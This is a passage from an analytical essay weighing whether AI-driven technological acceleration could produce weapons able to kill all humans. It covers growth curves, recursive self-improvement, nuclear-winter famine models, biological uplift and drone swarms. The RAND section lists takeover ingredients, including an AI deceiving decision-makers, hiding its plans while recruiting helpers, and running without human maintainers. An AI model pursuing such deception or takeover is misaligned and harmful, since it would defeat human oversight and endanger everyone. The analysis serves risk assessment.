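This evidence against acceleration is weaker than it looks. Modis reports that the two curves fit the data about equally well except at the most recent point, which the exponential curve overestimates. The midpoint of his S-curve also coincides with the last milestone, so he has no data from the half in which growth slows. His case therefore depends heavily on his judgement that nothing since the 1990s ranks with the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He suggests that a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields might count as the next milestone around 2033. If the AI systems of the mid-2020s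 already count, the gap since the last milestone is about thirty years, which is shorter than the S-curve predicts but much longer than the exponential curve predicts.

Someone could easily turn Modis's dates into a forecast of extinction. One of his sources, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, had listed two future milestones without dates: human activities devastate species and the environment, and then humans disappear. The logistic curve would put the disappearance in 2078. Modis mentions this possibility but calls other candidates for that year, such as teleportation or the creation of life, more realistic. The curve supplies only the date, which would be the same for any event put in that place on the list.

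### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Curves fitted to the distant past cannot show whether AI will change the feedback, so critics and supporters argue about how research works. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for runaway machine intelligence rests on growth assumptions that lack enough support. According to Harris's summary of the paper, one of his examples is Moore's law, the observation that computer hardware capacity doubles roughly every two years. The trend held from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry put vastly more money and labour into research. By one leading estimate, the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold.

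Walsh uses simple arithmetic to show that a system could improve itself forever and still gain only a limited amount of intelligence. Suppose it starts at 100 on some scale of intelligence and improves by 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, with each gain half the one before. Its score will never pass 200.

Progress could still accelerate despite diminishing returns, because AI could also increase the amount of research. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of AI capability requires twice as much research as the one before, but triples the amount of research AI systems can do each month. Each doubling then takes two-thirds as long as the last: 12 months, 8 months, a little over 5, and so on. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into 36 months. If ideas became harder to find at the same rate but each doubling multiplied research capacity by only 1.5, the doublings would take 12,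 16 and 21 months, and progress would slow down.

A commenter on Harris's summary responds to the objection about diminishing returns by citing economic models by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023). In these models, growth can become hyperbolic despite steep diminishing returns if AI can do most economically useful work and the proceeds can pay for more AI workers. Another commenter answers that Thorstad treated diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt, not as decisive, and asked for positive evidence strong enough to outweigh those reasons.

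Thorstad does not find that evidence in the best-known arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater ability led to the computer, while the average person designed hardly anything of importance. Thorstad objects that this example shows at most that the relationship held at one point, whereas an intelligence explosion requires it to keep holding as intelligence rises. Bostrom argued that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, but design effort was rising steeply, so the doublings are not evidence that constant effort is enough.

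Another objection is that AI progress depends on algorithms, data, chips and experiments, and the slowest of these may hold back the rest. Supporters of the premise reply that developers can often substitute one input for another. A company that runs short of data, for example, can look for algorithms that learn from less, or use computing power to generate more. But substitution has limits, and nobody knows how far it can go when computing power for experiments is scarce.

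Walsh adds that thinking faster doesn't necessarily mean thinking better, since a dog whose brain ran at many times the normal speed would still be unlikely to play chess. He also distinguishes the ability to perform a task from the ability to improve one's own learning. In 2016 he pointed out that deep learning, the method behind most advances at the time, had become much better at recognising speech but no better at improving deep learning, which people still had to do. This part of his argument is now the most dated, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research.

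Walsh also mentions physical and mathematical limits. No machine can solve certain problems, however intelligent it is, and others take too long even for a computer whose speed grows exponentially. He accepts that these limits may lie well above human intelligence. If they do, technology could still accelerate before reaching them, and they might take effect too late to matter for weapons. In 2016 he expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that their abilities would then grow at a runaway pace.

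Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides are arguing about different claims. Thorstad disputes that machine intelligence will quickly rise orders of magnitude above the human level. One of Harris's commenters would call it a singularity if the economy grew more than tenfold in a decade, which could happen with people still in control. Thorstad objects to this kind of redefinition and told Into AI Safety that a weaker claim needs an entirely different discussion. His objection is fair in a debate about the word "singularity", but premise A is about technology in general. A tenfold expansion of the economy could satisfy it if the growth came from faster invention, even if Thorstad is right about superintelligence.

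### How the choice of scale affects the answer

Whether intelligence is accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if one measures the logarithm of intelligence. According to Harris, Thorstad cites research in which exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in chess, Go, and predicting weather and protein shapes. The most advanced chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Thorstad thinks it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

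Whether the chess result looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Under the usual rating system, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. If a program gained 400 points every few years, the same improvement would be linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's.

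Hyperbolic growth is less sensitive to this problem. If x reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so switching to a logarithmic scale does not remove the singularity. The objection is therefore stronger against people who predict exponential growth and call it a singularity than against people who predict a true mathematical one.

Another version of the objection is that forecasts about intelligence mean nothing because nobody can define it. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection but, following Chalmers, doesn't think it is decisive. Forecasters could instead ask whether machines will soon far outperform people on all of a hundred different reasoning tests. If so, it would be little reassurance to say that this was not really intelligence. For weapons research, the most useful measure would be how quickly laboratories produce working devices.

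### What the measurements of 2026 show

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

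The feedback exponent, e, can't be inferred from the shorter doubling time alone, even though it looks like acceleration. AI companies were also rapidly adding money, staff and chips, and enough extra input could speed up progress even if e were negative. The tasks are mostly software work, and someone still needs to check the results of a system that fails half the time.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether the feedback would keep speeding up progress in AI capabilities if the supply of human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their basic model it begins when e rises above zero.

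Three quantities determine the answer:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

Each of the three is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If their product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a bigger one. If it is below 1, growth gradually stops unless people keep adding inputs.

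For the return to research, they use a value of 1, based on estimates that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. On this scale, the response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. The product therefore passes 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach this threshold.

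The measured effect seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true product lower. They conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, although the feedback is getting stronger.

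This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, from 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Using the tenfold figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the reported 9%. The threshold rises if research effort is now growing much more than threefold a year, and there are signs that it is. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows enough about their spending to settle the question.

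Evidence about the contribution of AI to AI research points upwards but is hard to translate into research effort:

| Evidence, as reported by Cunningham and colleagues | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, 2026 | Work 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Workers judged their own output |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About eight times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More lines of code do not mean proportionately more progress |
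| Comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude | Claude did better 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for models from 2025 | Choosing well is one part of research |
| Tests of AI research skills | Models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems | Models often failed at complex debugging |

Even a real acceleration might stop early. AI systems are better at improving some parts of model training than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". Suppose a job takes 100 hours of computing, half on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it cannot. If AI makes the first process ten times as efficient, the job takes 55 hours, and no further improvement to that process could bring it below 50. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI learned to speed up the other half.

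Acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at tasks whose answers can be checked quickly and easily, such as coding, mathematics and tuning algorithms, but much more slowly at messier work. Those narrow skills are enough to drive the feedback loop in AI research, so algorithmic efficiency could grow explosively without the wider economy doing so. Discoveries could still spill over into other areas. A narrow system might find a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help almost everywhere.

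AI progress can also speed itself up through money. More capable AI earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which pays for more chips, which are used to produce more capable AI. This loop makes acceleration more likely, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly than the loop through algorithms. It also depends on physical construction, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

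Forecasters disagree as well. In a METR study published in August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing power (chips and better algorithms combined) would become three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% probability to a different event, that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, even full automation of AI research may not set off Good's intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough or some other input runs short.

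### From faster software to faster weapons

Nearly all of this evidence concerns software, but most weapons also require physical work. Suppose, for illustration, that a new weapon takes ten years to develop, with two years for design and software and eight for obtaining materials, building and testing prototypes, and setting up a factory. If AI cut the design and software work to nothing, the weapon would still take eight years, only 1.25 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require completing all the work, including the physical steps, in one year.

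Some of those steps are hard to speed up. Cells and animals take time to respond to an agent, and to learn whether a material lasts, engineers have to stress it for a long time or rely on a simulation. Simulations can replace many trials, but only after someone has checked them against real results. American nuclear laboratories have worked without explosive tests since 1992, using computer models that draw on data from about a thousand earlier tests. No such data would exist for a weapon based on a new principle, so its makers could not be confident that it worked until they had tested it.

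Building factories and obtaining raw materials also take time. A state that wants more nuclear warheads needs uranium or plutonium and the plants to produce it, however much its designers know. The robot-built factories that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would remove much of this constraint, but faster progress on coding tasks is not evidence that manufacturing will accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues can imagine breakthroughs in computational chemistry leading to new materials while progress in less self-contained fields stays slow.

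The delay is shortest where armed forces already own the hardware. New control software can turn remotely piloted drones into autonomous weapons without building a new factory, and an army can install it across a fleet in days or weeks. Walsh expected even quite limited AI to have a large effect on war. Faster progress in software alone could therefore change how quickly existing weapons find targets and fire long before it produced any new means of killing everyone.

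## Testing whether nuclear or biological weapons could kill everyone

Faster software might help existing weapons find their targets and fire sooner, but premise B concerns how many people a weapon can kill. Nuclear and biological weapons are the usual candidates for killing everyone. Scientists who model nuclear war have not found that it would do so, although a 2026 Scripps News article on AI and extinction described nuclear weapons as "generally understood to be capable of killing off all human life". In the best-known estimate of the famine that would follow a war in which Russia fought the United States and its allies, more than five billion people die and roughly a billion survive.

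### Why the last people are the hardest to kill

Most people live close together and eat food that others grow and deliver, so a weapon could kill most of humanity without reaching every inhabited place. To kill everyone, it would also have to reach desert herders, remote islanders, submarine crews, the staff of polar research stations and people in well-stocked shelters. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, adds that for humanity to go extinct, any survivors would have to be unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

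Even an event that killed 99.99% of today's roughly 8.3 billion people would leave about 830,000 alive. As the number of survivors falls, those who remain are harder to reach and have had longer to prepare.

Past epidemics fell far short of killing everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. By one estimate, the diseases that European colonists carried to the Americas in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries killed 90% of the indigenous population, but descendants of the survivors still live there. Isolation can also protect a population. In 1918, American Samoa kept infected ships away and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its people.

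Isolation protects islanders from infection and from most attacks, but it cuts them off from imported fuel, fertiliser and medicine. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines this problem for New Zealand in a nuclear winter. It assumes that all trade stops, even with Australia, and leaves out food awaiting export because that would help only for a while. An island that could feed itself might still attract more refugees than it could support.

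Stored food gives people time to plant hardier crops or move somewhere warmer, and so do shelters, but only until the food runs out. In the largest nuclear war that scientists have recently modelled, the worst cold comes in the first few years and the climate takes about a decade to recover. People sheltering with a year's food would have to come out during the worst cold, so they would need some way to produce food in those conditions.

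### How few survivors could rebuild a population

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. He doesn't explain how he got this figure, but it is consistent with an old rule of thumb in conservation biology that a population needs about 50 breeding individuals to avoid severe inbreeding in the short run and about 500 to preserve genetic variety in the long run. These numbers assume that everyone contributes equally to the next generation. Real populations include children, old people and people who never have children, so they need to be several times larger. The rule comes from work on animals, and nobody has tested it on people after a global catastrophe.

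Prehistory offers less evidence than people once thought that humanity can recover from a very small number of survivors. Some researchers believed that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago had nearly wiped out our species, but according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, more recent evidence makes that unlikely.

The total number of survivors also matters less than where they are. Five thousand people in one fertile valley could share skills and find partners, whereas the same number in 250 separate bands of 20 might lose one band after another to bad harvests or accidents. A population of 5,000 that grew by 1% a year would reach a million in about 530 years, and one that shrank by 1% a year would take about 460 years to fall below 50. Extinction could come centuries after the war that caused it, so a forecast of extinction *by 2100* would be wrong even if the war happened in 2090 and the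 survivors never recovered.

If the threshold is 5,000 survivors, a weapon would have to kill 99.99994% of humanity. A war that left a billion people alive would leave 200,000 times that number.

### From the explosions to the famine

A nuclear explosion releases heat, a blast wave and radiation. The heat can set fire to materials kilometres away. The blast knocks down buildings, breaks gas pipes and electrical lines, and starts more fires. If there is enough to burn, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends a column of hot smoke upwards.

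The smoke's effect on the climate depends on how high it rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the rain clouds, can stay for years. Sunlight warms the dark particles there, which makes them rise higher. They spread around the world and block part of the sunlight, so the land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and less rain falls. The smoke also damages the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground once the sky clears.

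In 2022, ten climate, crop and fishery scientists followed this chain through to food supplies. They considered six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, and assumed that each came from a week-long war. They put the resulting changes in temperature, rain and sunlight into models of four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and of wild fisheries. They then calculated how many calories each country would have after its stored food ran out.

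| War | Warheads | Soot reaching the upper atmosphere | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
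| Russia against the United States and its allies | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. In the smallest war, calories from the four crops fall by 7% over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since global records began in 1961. In the largest, they fall by about 90% three to four years after the war. People catch far too few fish to make up the difference. Famine in the largest war kills about 15 times as many people as the explosions do.

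The last column depends heavily on what people do. The modellers assumed that international food trade stopped, that people ate half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country gave as many people as possible just enough food to survive and gave the rest nothing. If people instead ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world, the war with 47 million tonnes of soot would leave enough food for everyone.

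No such sharing would save everyone in the largest war. In most countries, less than a quarter of the population would survive the second year. Australia would do much better because wheat would supply almost half of its calories once trade stopped, and in the model its wheat harvest increases or falls only slightly. New Zealand would also suffer less than most. Of the 6.7 billion people living in the countries studied in 2010, an estimated 1.0 to 1.4 billion would survive, depending on how much the direct deaths and the famine deaths overlap.

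The true number could be higher or lower. The model covers only the effects of soot and leaves out radioactive contamination, destroyed ports and power stations, and collapsed supply chains in the countries at war. It also leaves out most of what people might invent to feed themselves. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets for the 150-million-tonne case from "resilient foods", which people could still produce with much less sunlight. The paper warns that its results depend on how much industry, energy and trade remain.

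Because some inhabited regions would stay liveable, these results count against premise B for present arsenals.

### The dispute over how much soot would rise

Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts the famine estimates above with the work of Reisner and colleagues (2019), who predicted that a war would produce and spread less soot and so have milder effects.

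*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) traces this dispute to the 1980s. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly concluded that nuclear war would probably disrupt the climate severely, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have mostly disagreed. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker's own climate, and the physicist Edward Teller replied that nobody knew enough to be sure.

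Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, because the danger undermines the case for being able to strike first. He acknowledges that neither side has been politically neutral and that the laboratories' criticisms are sometimes fair. Such an interest is a reason to check a scientist's assumptions carefully, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises.

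Wildfires provide some evidence about nuclear winter. Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further, as models of nuclear winter predict. The smoke spread around the world and lasted for many months. But the fires produced at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the largest modelled war produces 7,500 times as much. The fires also burned trees, so they are weak evidence of how a modern city would burn.

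*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by the US Congress, found the greatest uncertainties in the fires and their smoke, and in how people would respond to the damage. Nobody has good data on how much flammable material modern cities contain, whether rubble burns as readily as standing buildings, how much firefighters could do, or how much soot would be washed out by rain as the smoke rose.

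Such uncertainties multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best estimate is 50 million tonnes of soot, found by multiplying three quantities: the material burned, the share that turns into soot and the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. If each could be as low as half or as high as double its best estimate, the total could be anywhere from about 6 million to 400 million tonnes.

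The committee also questioned the war scenarios used in earlier models. Many studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than exist today. Some assumed that states would fire their entire arsenals, but the committee thought they would be more likely to fire about half. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the famine study's worst case. The committee ran no models and did not estimate the outcome of any scenario, so its report does not settle how many people would die. Its remit did not include radioactive fallout.

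A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly in December 2024 is preparing a broader assessment. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists radiological effects in the panel's mandate alongside climate, farming and public health. Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026) reports that the panel's chair, Ana María Cetto, expected it to publish in 2027.

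After the panel's first meeting, Masao Tomonaga, one of its deputy chairs and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters that the panel hoped to demonstrate that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. If he meant extinction, the published famine estimates do not support this.

In the dispute over soot, neither side's results imply extinction. About a billion people survive the worst case if the university scientists are right, and present arsenals are even further from killing everyone if the weapons laboratories are right. A much harsher outcome would require some effect that the models underestimate or omit. The committee mentioned one possibility, that changes in snow and ice might bring on long-lasting ice-age conditions. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but he expects that it would leave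 people much less able to deal with other threats.

### Larger arsenals in a richer world

Present arsenals may be a poor guide to those of 2100. In *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, Shulman (2020) agrees that a war fought with current weapons is very unlikely to kill everyone directly. But he argues that an all-out war could become much more likely to cause extinction, because a richer world could afford far more weapons.

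He notes that the world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War, against 14,000 when he wrote. The United States was spending over $700 billion a year on its armed forces, about a thirtieth of its national income, compared with about a tenth in the 1950s and 1960s. He estimates that an additional warhead costs about $20 million and an intercontinental missile $50 million to $100 million with everything included. If the United States and China returned to the spending levels of the 1950s and gave half the money to nuclear forces, he calculates, each could build more than 20,000 missiles with several warheads apiece. Together they could have millions of warheads within a decade or so.

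The arithmetic supports the missile estimate but only partly supports the warhead estimate. A tenth of American national income was then about $2.1 trillion a year. Half of that would buy 21,000 missiles a year at $50 million each, or 210,000 in a decade. With five warheads per missile, the United States alone would have about a million warheads, but only if the four extra warheads on each missile cost nothing. If each extra warhead cost $20 million, a five-warhead missile would cost $130 million, and the same budget would buy about 80,000 missiles carrying 400,000 warheads. Reaching millions would require cheaper production, which Shulman expects. Even 400,000 warheads for each country would total more than 60 times the number that all nuclear states have today.

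Such an arsenal would remove one reason to expect survivors. Vermeer argues that there are too few warheads today to irradiate all usable farmland. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of agricultural land, so there is now one warhead for roughly every 4,000 square kilometres. With 800,000 warheads, there would be one for every 60 square kilometres.

Some effects of a nuclear war would not grow in proportion to the number of warheads. Bombs aimed at places that had already burned would add little soot, and the National Academies committee noted that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. The extra danger would come mainly from fallout and from attacks on places that a smaller arsenal would spare. Shulman mentions warheads that are more radioactive, as well as biological weapons and drones used alongside nuclear weapons, which might kill people the bombs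 had missed.

Wealth alone has not produced such arsenals. The world economy has grown enormously since the 1980s, so governments could have afforded more warheads, but they chose to cut the number by more than four-fifths. They could reverse that choice, and Ross observes that essentially all nuclear states are now modernising or expanding their forces. But a decade of spending at Cold War levels would be visible to everyone, and much more would have to happen before anyone fired hundreds of thousands of warheads at farms and islands. Shulman's argument makes premise B more plausible later in the century, as long as rapid growth follows from premise A and an arms race from premise C.

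### RAND's search for a way AI could kill everyone

In 2025, Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an engineer and a mathematician, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed, and then looked for a counterexample. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

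They examined nuclear war, disease and the deliberate heating of the planet. The table is based on Vermeer's account and the quotations in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025).

| Means | What it would require | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A government gives AI a part in launch decisions, or AI deceives the people who decide or takes control without permission | No plausible way to cause extinction |
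| Pathogens | AI obtains and spreads them, then finds and kills the communities that isolate themselves | Unable to say whether extinction is likely; cannot rule it out |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | Somebody makes a few hundred million tonnes and hides the purpose | A true extinction threat, but it is unclear what AI would contribute |

For nuclear weapons, the RAND team assumed that AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads. Even if it aimed them at the places with the most to burn, they would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, RAND also concluded that existing safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", though this could change if governments built AI into the decision chain. The finding that some people would survive would still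 hold if those safeguards failed, because it depends on the weapons themselves.

Whether disease could kill everyone depends on whether it would reach isolated communities. Vermeer considers a pandemic a plausible extinction threat in principle, but people would keep away from one another as soon as they understood what was happening. To kill the survivors, an attacker would have to act again after the first wave, and by then most of the people who run power stations and data centres might be dead. Vermeer and co-authors expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

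In the team's third case, enough of certain industrial gases would leave no habitable region on Earth. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. The quantity of gas needed is less than the mass of plastic that the world makes each year, so industry could produce it, but hiding production on that scale from international monitoring would be difficult. This case was the clearest challenge to the team's hypothesis, and it does not depend on AI or involve any weapon that armed forces now possess.

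The team used the three cases to identify four things an AI would need to kill everyone: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks an AI lacking any one of them would fail, but that someone might plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The list applies to an AI acting on its own behalf. Two governments at war would not need a secret plan or machines that run without human maintainers, but they would also have little reason to hunt down the last survivors.

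The authors concluded that none of the three means could plausibly cause extinction unless someone was trying to bring it about. But they also wrote that a catastrophe could leave enough survivors to recover but make them far more vulnerable to the next disaster, so the risk of extinction could still be high. A war followed by an unrelated famine or eruption could then end the species without anyone intending it.

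The long record of human survival suggests that this danger is modest. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural events have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing our extinction in any given year. At that rate, the chance over a thousand years is about 0.1%. For most of that record, people were few and had no industry. But they knew how to live without it, and they did not start out among ruined cities and failed harvests.

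The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on such dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superhuman AI need not limit itself to three methods chosen by people. It also argues that AI could take control first and kill everyone later. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, or about one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the country, and led that country of nine million to surrender.

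The objection about methods is sound, because failing to find a way among three candidates does not show that no way exists. The Rotterdam example is weaker support for a forecast of extinction. It shows that an attacker can take over a country by killing a few of its people, but most Dutch people survived the occupation. To cause extinction, the AI would still need a reason to kill the people it controlled and a working means of doing it.

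### What help with biology does and does not change

Estimates of the chance of an engineered disease causing human extinction differ widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts researchers who called it "extremely low" with the philosopher Toby Ord, who put it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because Ord's covers existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks disease would most plausibly cause extinction in combination with something else.

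A small group might want to kill everyone. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to develop a biological weapon and carried out attacks with a nerve agent. It wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members, about as many people as Vermeer thinks could revive the species. The cult didn't have anything close to the means to do this, so much of the worry about AI is that it might provide them to a similar group.

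In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with help from AI models and others with only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome. This is good evidence that the models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. However, a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit, and the models dated from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for their successors.

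Companies have since reported stronger capabilities. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card describing its safety tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. Its finding does not contradict the trial, because it concerns groups with money and expertise.

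Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that better designs lead easily to working weapons. He told Scripps News that laboratory work is like building with Legos without instructions, because every step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a good design were enough, he said, developing new medicines would be easy. He also said that designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but attacks remain rare because laws and controls on supplies work.

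Supporters of the extinction forecast have two answers. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a superintelligent AI could trick a person into doing the work, since many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks an AI could use an automated laboratory instead of a human helper. Both answers concern future systems, so Xing's objection is strong against claims about present models. It would weaken if automated laboratories became able to correct their own mistakes, but a weapon would still have to reach isolated communities.

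For the same reason, evidence that AI helps novices is only weak evidence about extinction. Suppose AI doubled the share of novices who could complete the laboratory work from 5% to 10% (these numbers are invented). Twice as many people could then attempt an attack. If each attempt had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the total risk would roughly double but remain tiny, because the help would not make any single attempt more likely to spread despite quarantines, vaccines and distance. The risk of a smaller epidemic would also double, which might be a serious matter for governments.

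The trial offers little reassurance about states, either. A government that wanted biological weapons would hire experienced scientists, and states have run large programmes in the past without AI. Because the trial tested beginners, it did not measure how much AI helps such experts do things they could not otherwise do, or whether it helps defenders just as much. Researchers would need to know both to find out whether AI makes extinction by disease more likely.

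## Testing whether drone swarms and future weapons could kill everyone

Nuclear war and disease both leave survivors in places that the bombs or infection don't reach. A drone that chose its own targets might be able to search for those survivors. Whether swarms of such drones could satisfy premise B depends largely on how many an attacker would need, how far they could fly and what they would cost.

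### Turchin's conditions for a deadly swarm

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film in which drones weighing about 100 grams recognise and kill people. Most debate about such weapons concerned law and morality, but Turchin asked in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* whether anyone could build enough of them to kill everyone.

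Turchin began with a model that leaves out defences and motives. Each drone destroys itself in killing one person, so killing a population rounded up to ten billion would take ten billion drones. The cheapest camera drones on sale in 2018 cost $30, which puts the total at $300 billion, excluding delivery. They could fly for about ten minutes and cover one or two kilometres. A billion of them at 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes and need large cargo ships. Turchin concluded that the drones of the time posed no danger of extinction.

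He then estimated how far the price could fall. He took $100 billion as the most a superpower would spend on such a weapon, which allows $10 per drone if every drone succeeds. He guessed that a $20 drone costs less than $10 in bulk, then applied an industrial cost model in which making a thousand times as many units cuts the unit cost to a seventh. This gave about $1.30 per drone, or tens of billions of drones for around $100 billion.

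Turchin names four conditions for swarms to become a global catastrophic risk:

- general AI arrives late compared with narrow AI and manufacturing;
- drones become very cheap, perhaps less than $1 each;
- defences against drones fall behind;
- great powers adopt swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians.

He adds that the drones, or the aircraft carrying them, would need a range of more than a thousand kilometres.

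The first condition fits poorly with premise A. If AI accelerates all technology, factories may well make drones for a dollar each, but general AI would probably arrive early too, and Turchin's scenario depends on it arriving late.

Few governments would want to kill everyone, so Turchin supposes that states build the swarms for an arms race and that an error or a hacker then turns them against the whole population. The software could be very simple, since it would only have to find a person, attack and repeat, so he infers that a swarm could cause extinction without any superintelligence. But the swarm could kill everyone only if it could already reach them, and a state preparing for war with one rival would have little reason to station drones within range of every village on Earth.

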